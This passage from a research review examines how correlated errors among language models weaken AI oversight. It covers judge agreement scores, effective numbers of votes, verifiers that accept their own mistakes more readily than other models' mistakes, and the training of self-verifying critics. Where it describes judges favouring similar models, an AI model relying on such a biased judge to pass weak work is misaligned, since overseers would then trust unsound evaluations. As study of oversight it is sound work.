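The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, so comparing results with them probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. A convincing wrong option will mislead many models, as it does many people. An error in the answer key would also make models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake.

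Comparing pairs of models avoids some of this difficulty because every pair answered the same questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a different model family therefore reduces the overlap in errors but leaves much of it.

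Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree, the score is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

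Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If the two models agree on 76% of questions, the score is 0.5. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives every option, not just its final choice.)

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

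In a comparison of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, the more capable models' mistakes overlapped more. These are correlations, so they don't show whether making a judge less similar to the model it judges, without changing anything else, would make it a better judge.

Newer work on panels of judges points the same way. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide roughly as much independent evidence as

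$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With six judges and a correlation of 0.42, this gives 1.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provided only about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

The benefit of mixing model families depends on which models are included. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, no lower than the 0.40 among Gemini models. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority vote did not always become more accurate, because a weaker judge can add independent mistakes as well as independent evidence.

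A smaller comparison in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems that both found by the number that at least one found. The overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and between 37% and 46% for reviews by different models. A second review by the same model found problems that the first had missed, and a review by a different model found somewhat more.

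### Judging one's own mistakes

Similar errors matter most when one model has to reject another's work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured a verifier's usefulness by subtracting the solver's own accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. About 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 points. If the verifier also accepts 90% of the wrong answers, only 60% of the accepted answers are correct, the same as without a verifier.

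Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from using a verifier from another model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose written solutions were more similar to their own. Further training in reasoning made the Qwen models better solvers and better judges of other families' work, but also more likely to accept their own errors.

Reasoning models may gain less from checking their own answers because they already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1–2% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. When an error remains in Qwen3's final answer, the model has often already missed it once, so a second check of the same kind is less likely to catch it.

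A high acceptance rate alone does not prove that two roles share a blind spot. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept the verifier fixed and found that it missed more errors when the solver was stronger. The paper attributes this to stronger solvers making subtler errors, which are harder for any verifier to catch, even one without the solver's weaknesses.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations more carefully. Six vision-language models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its own errors were.

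All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from another model, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

In the medical task, having the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer did not help much. The second attempt usually repeated the same misreading of the image, and in 79% of cases it gave the same error or a compatible one. Answering first worked much better in Zhou's mathematics experiment, probably because it let the model use reasoning that its original answer format had suppressed. Medical images are also a hard case, since the models accepted far fewer wrong answers on general image questions.

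### Errors that another role can uncover

A model can also know enough to correct an error but fail to do so in its current role. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistakes either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message and 28% of the time when it is in the model's own reply, that is a relative drop of 65%.

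Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average loss was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the loss by 89.3% without changing the weights. A critic with the right role prompt could therefore expose many of these errors even if it shared all its parameters with the writer.

But most of these errors came from outside the model that had to correct them, so the model was more likely to be able to recognize them. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as the user's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. To fix the rest, the models may need knowledge they lack or a better way of using the knowledge they have.

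Asking a narrower question can help a model catch errors it had accepted, without bringing in a different model. Jin and colleagues had a model produce a second answer and identify a visible detail that would distinguish it from the first, such as which side of the body an abnormality is on. The same model then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. In an early test, this check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

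Two wrong answers can also be less likely to match when they are written in different forms. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications. When two translations of the same description were both wrong, they had the same meaning 25.23% of the time if they were in the same formal language and 21.88% of the time if they were in different ones. On a second benchmark, the rates were 10.07% and 5.72%.

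Training can improve a model's checking more than a new prompt can. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that small models that practiced verification became much better at judging their own solutions and better at judging other models' solutions. Training only to produce solutions barely improved their checking and sometimes made it worse. SPC's critic also improved after practicing on five types of error.

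These gains fit the sampling argument, because a critic doesn't have to recognize an error reliably before training. If it catches the error once in 20 attempts on average, 100 attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time, and an outside check can reward that success. Developers can estimate this rate before training by having the critic review a known error many times under several role prompts. If it fails 1,000 times in a row, its success rate under those prompts is probably below 0.3%. An example from a person or a different model may then teach the critic faster than more self-play would.
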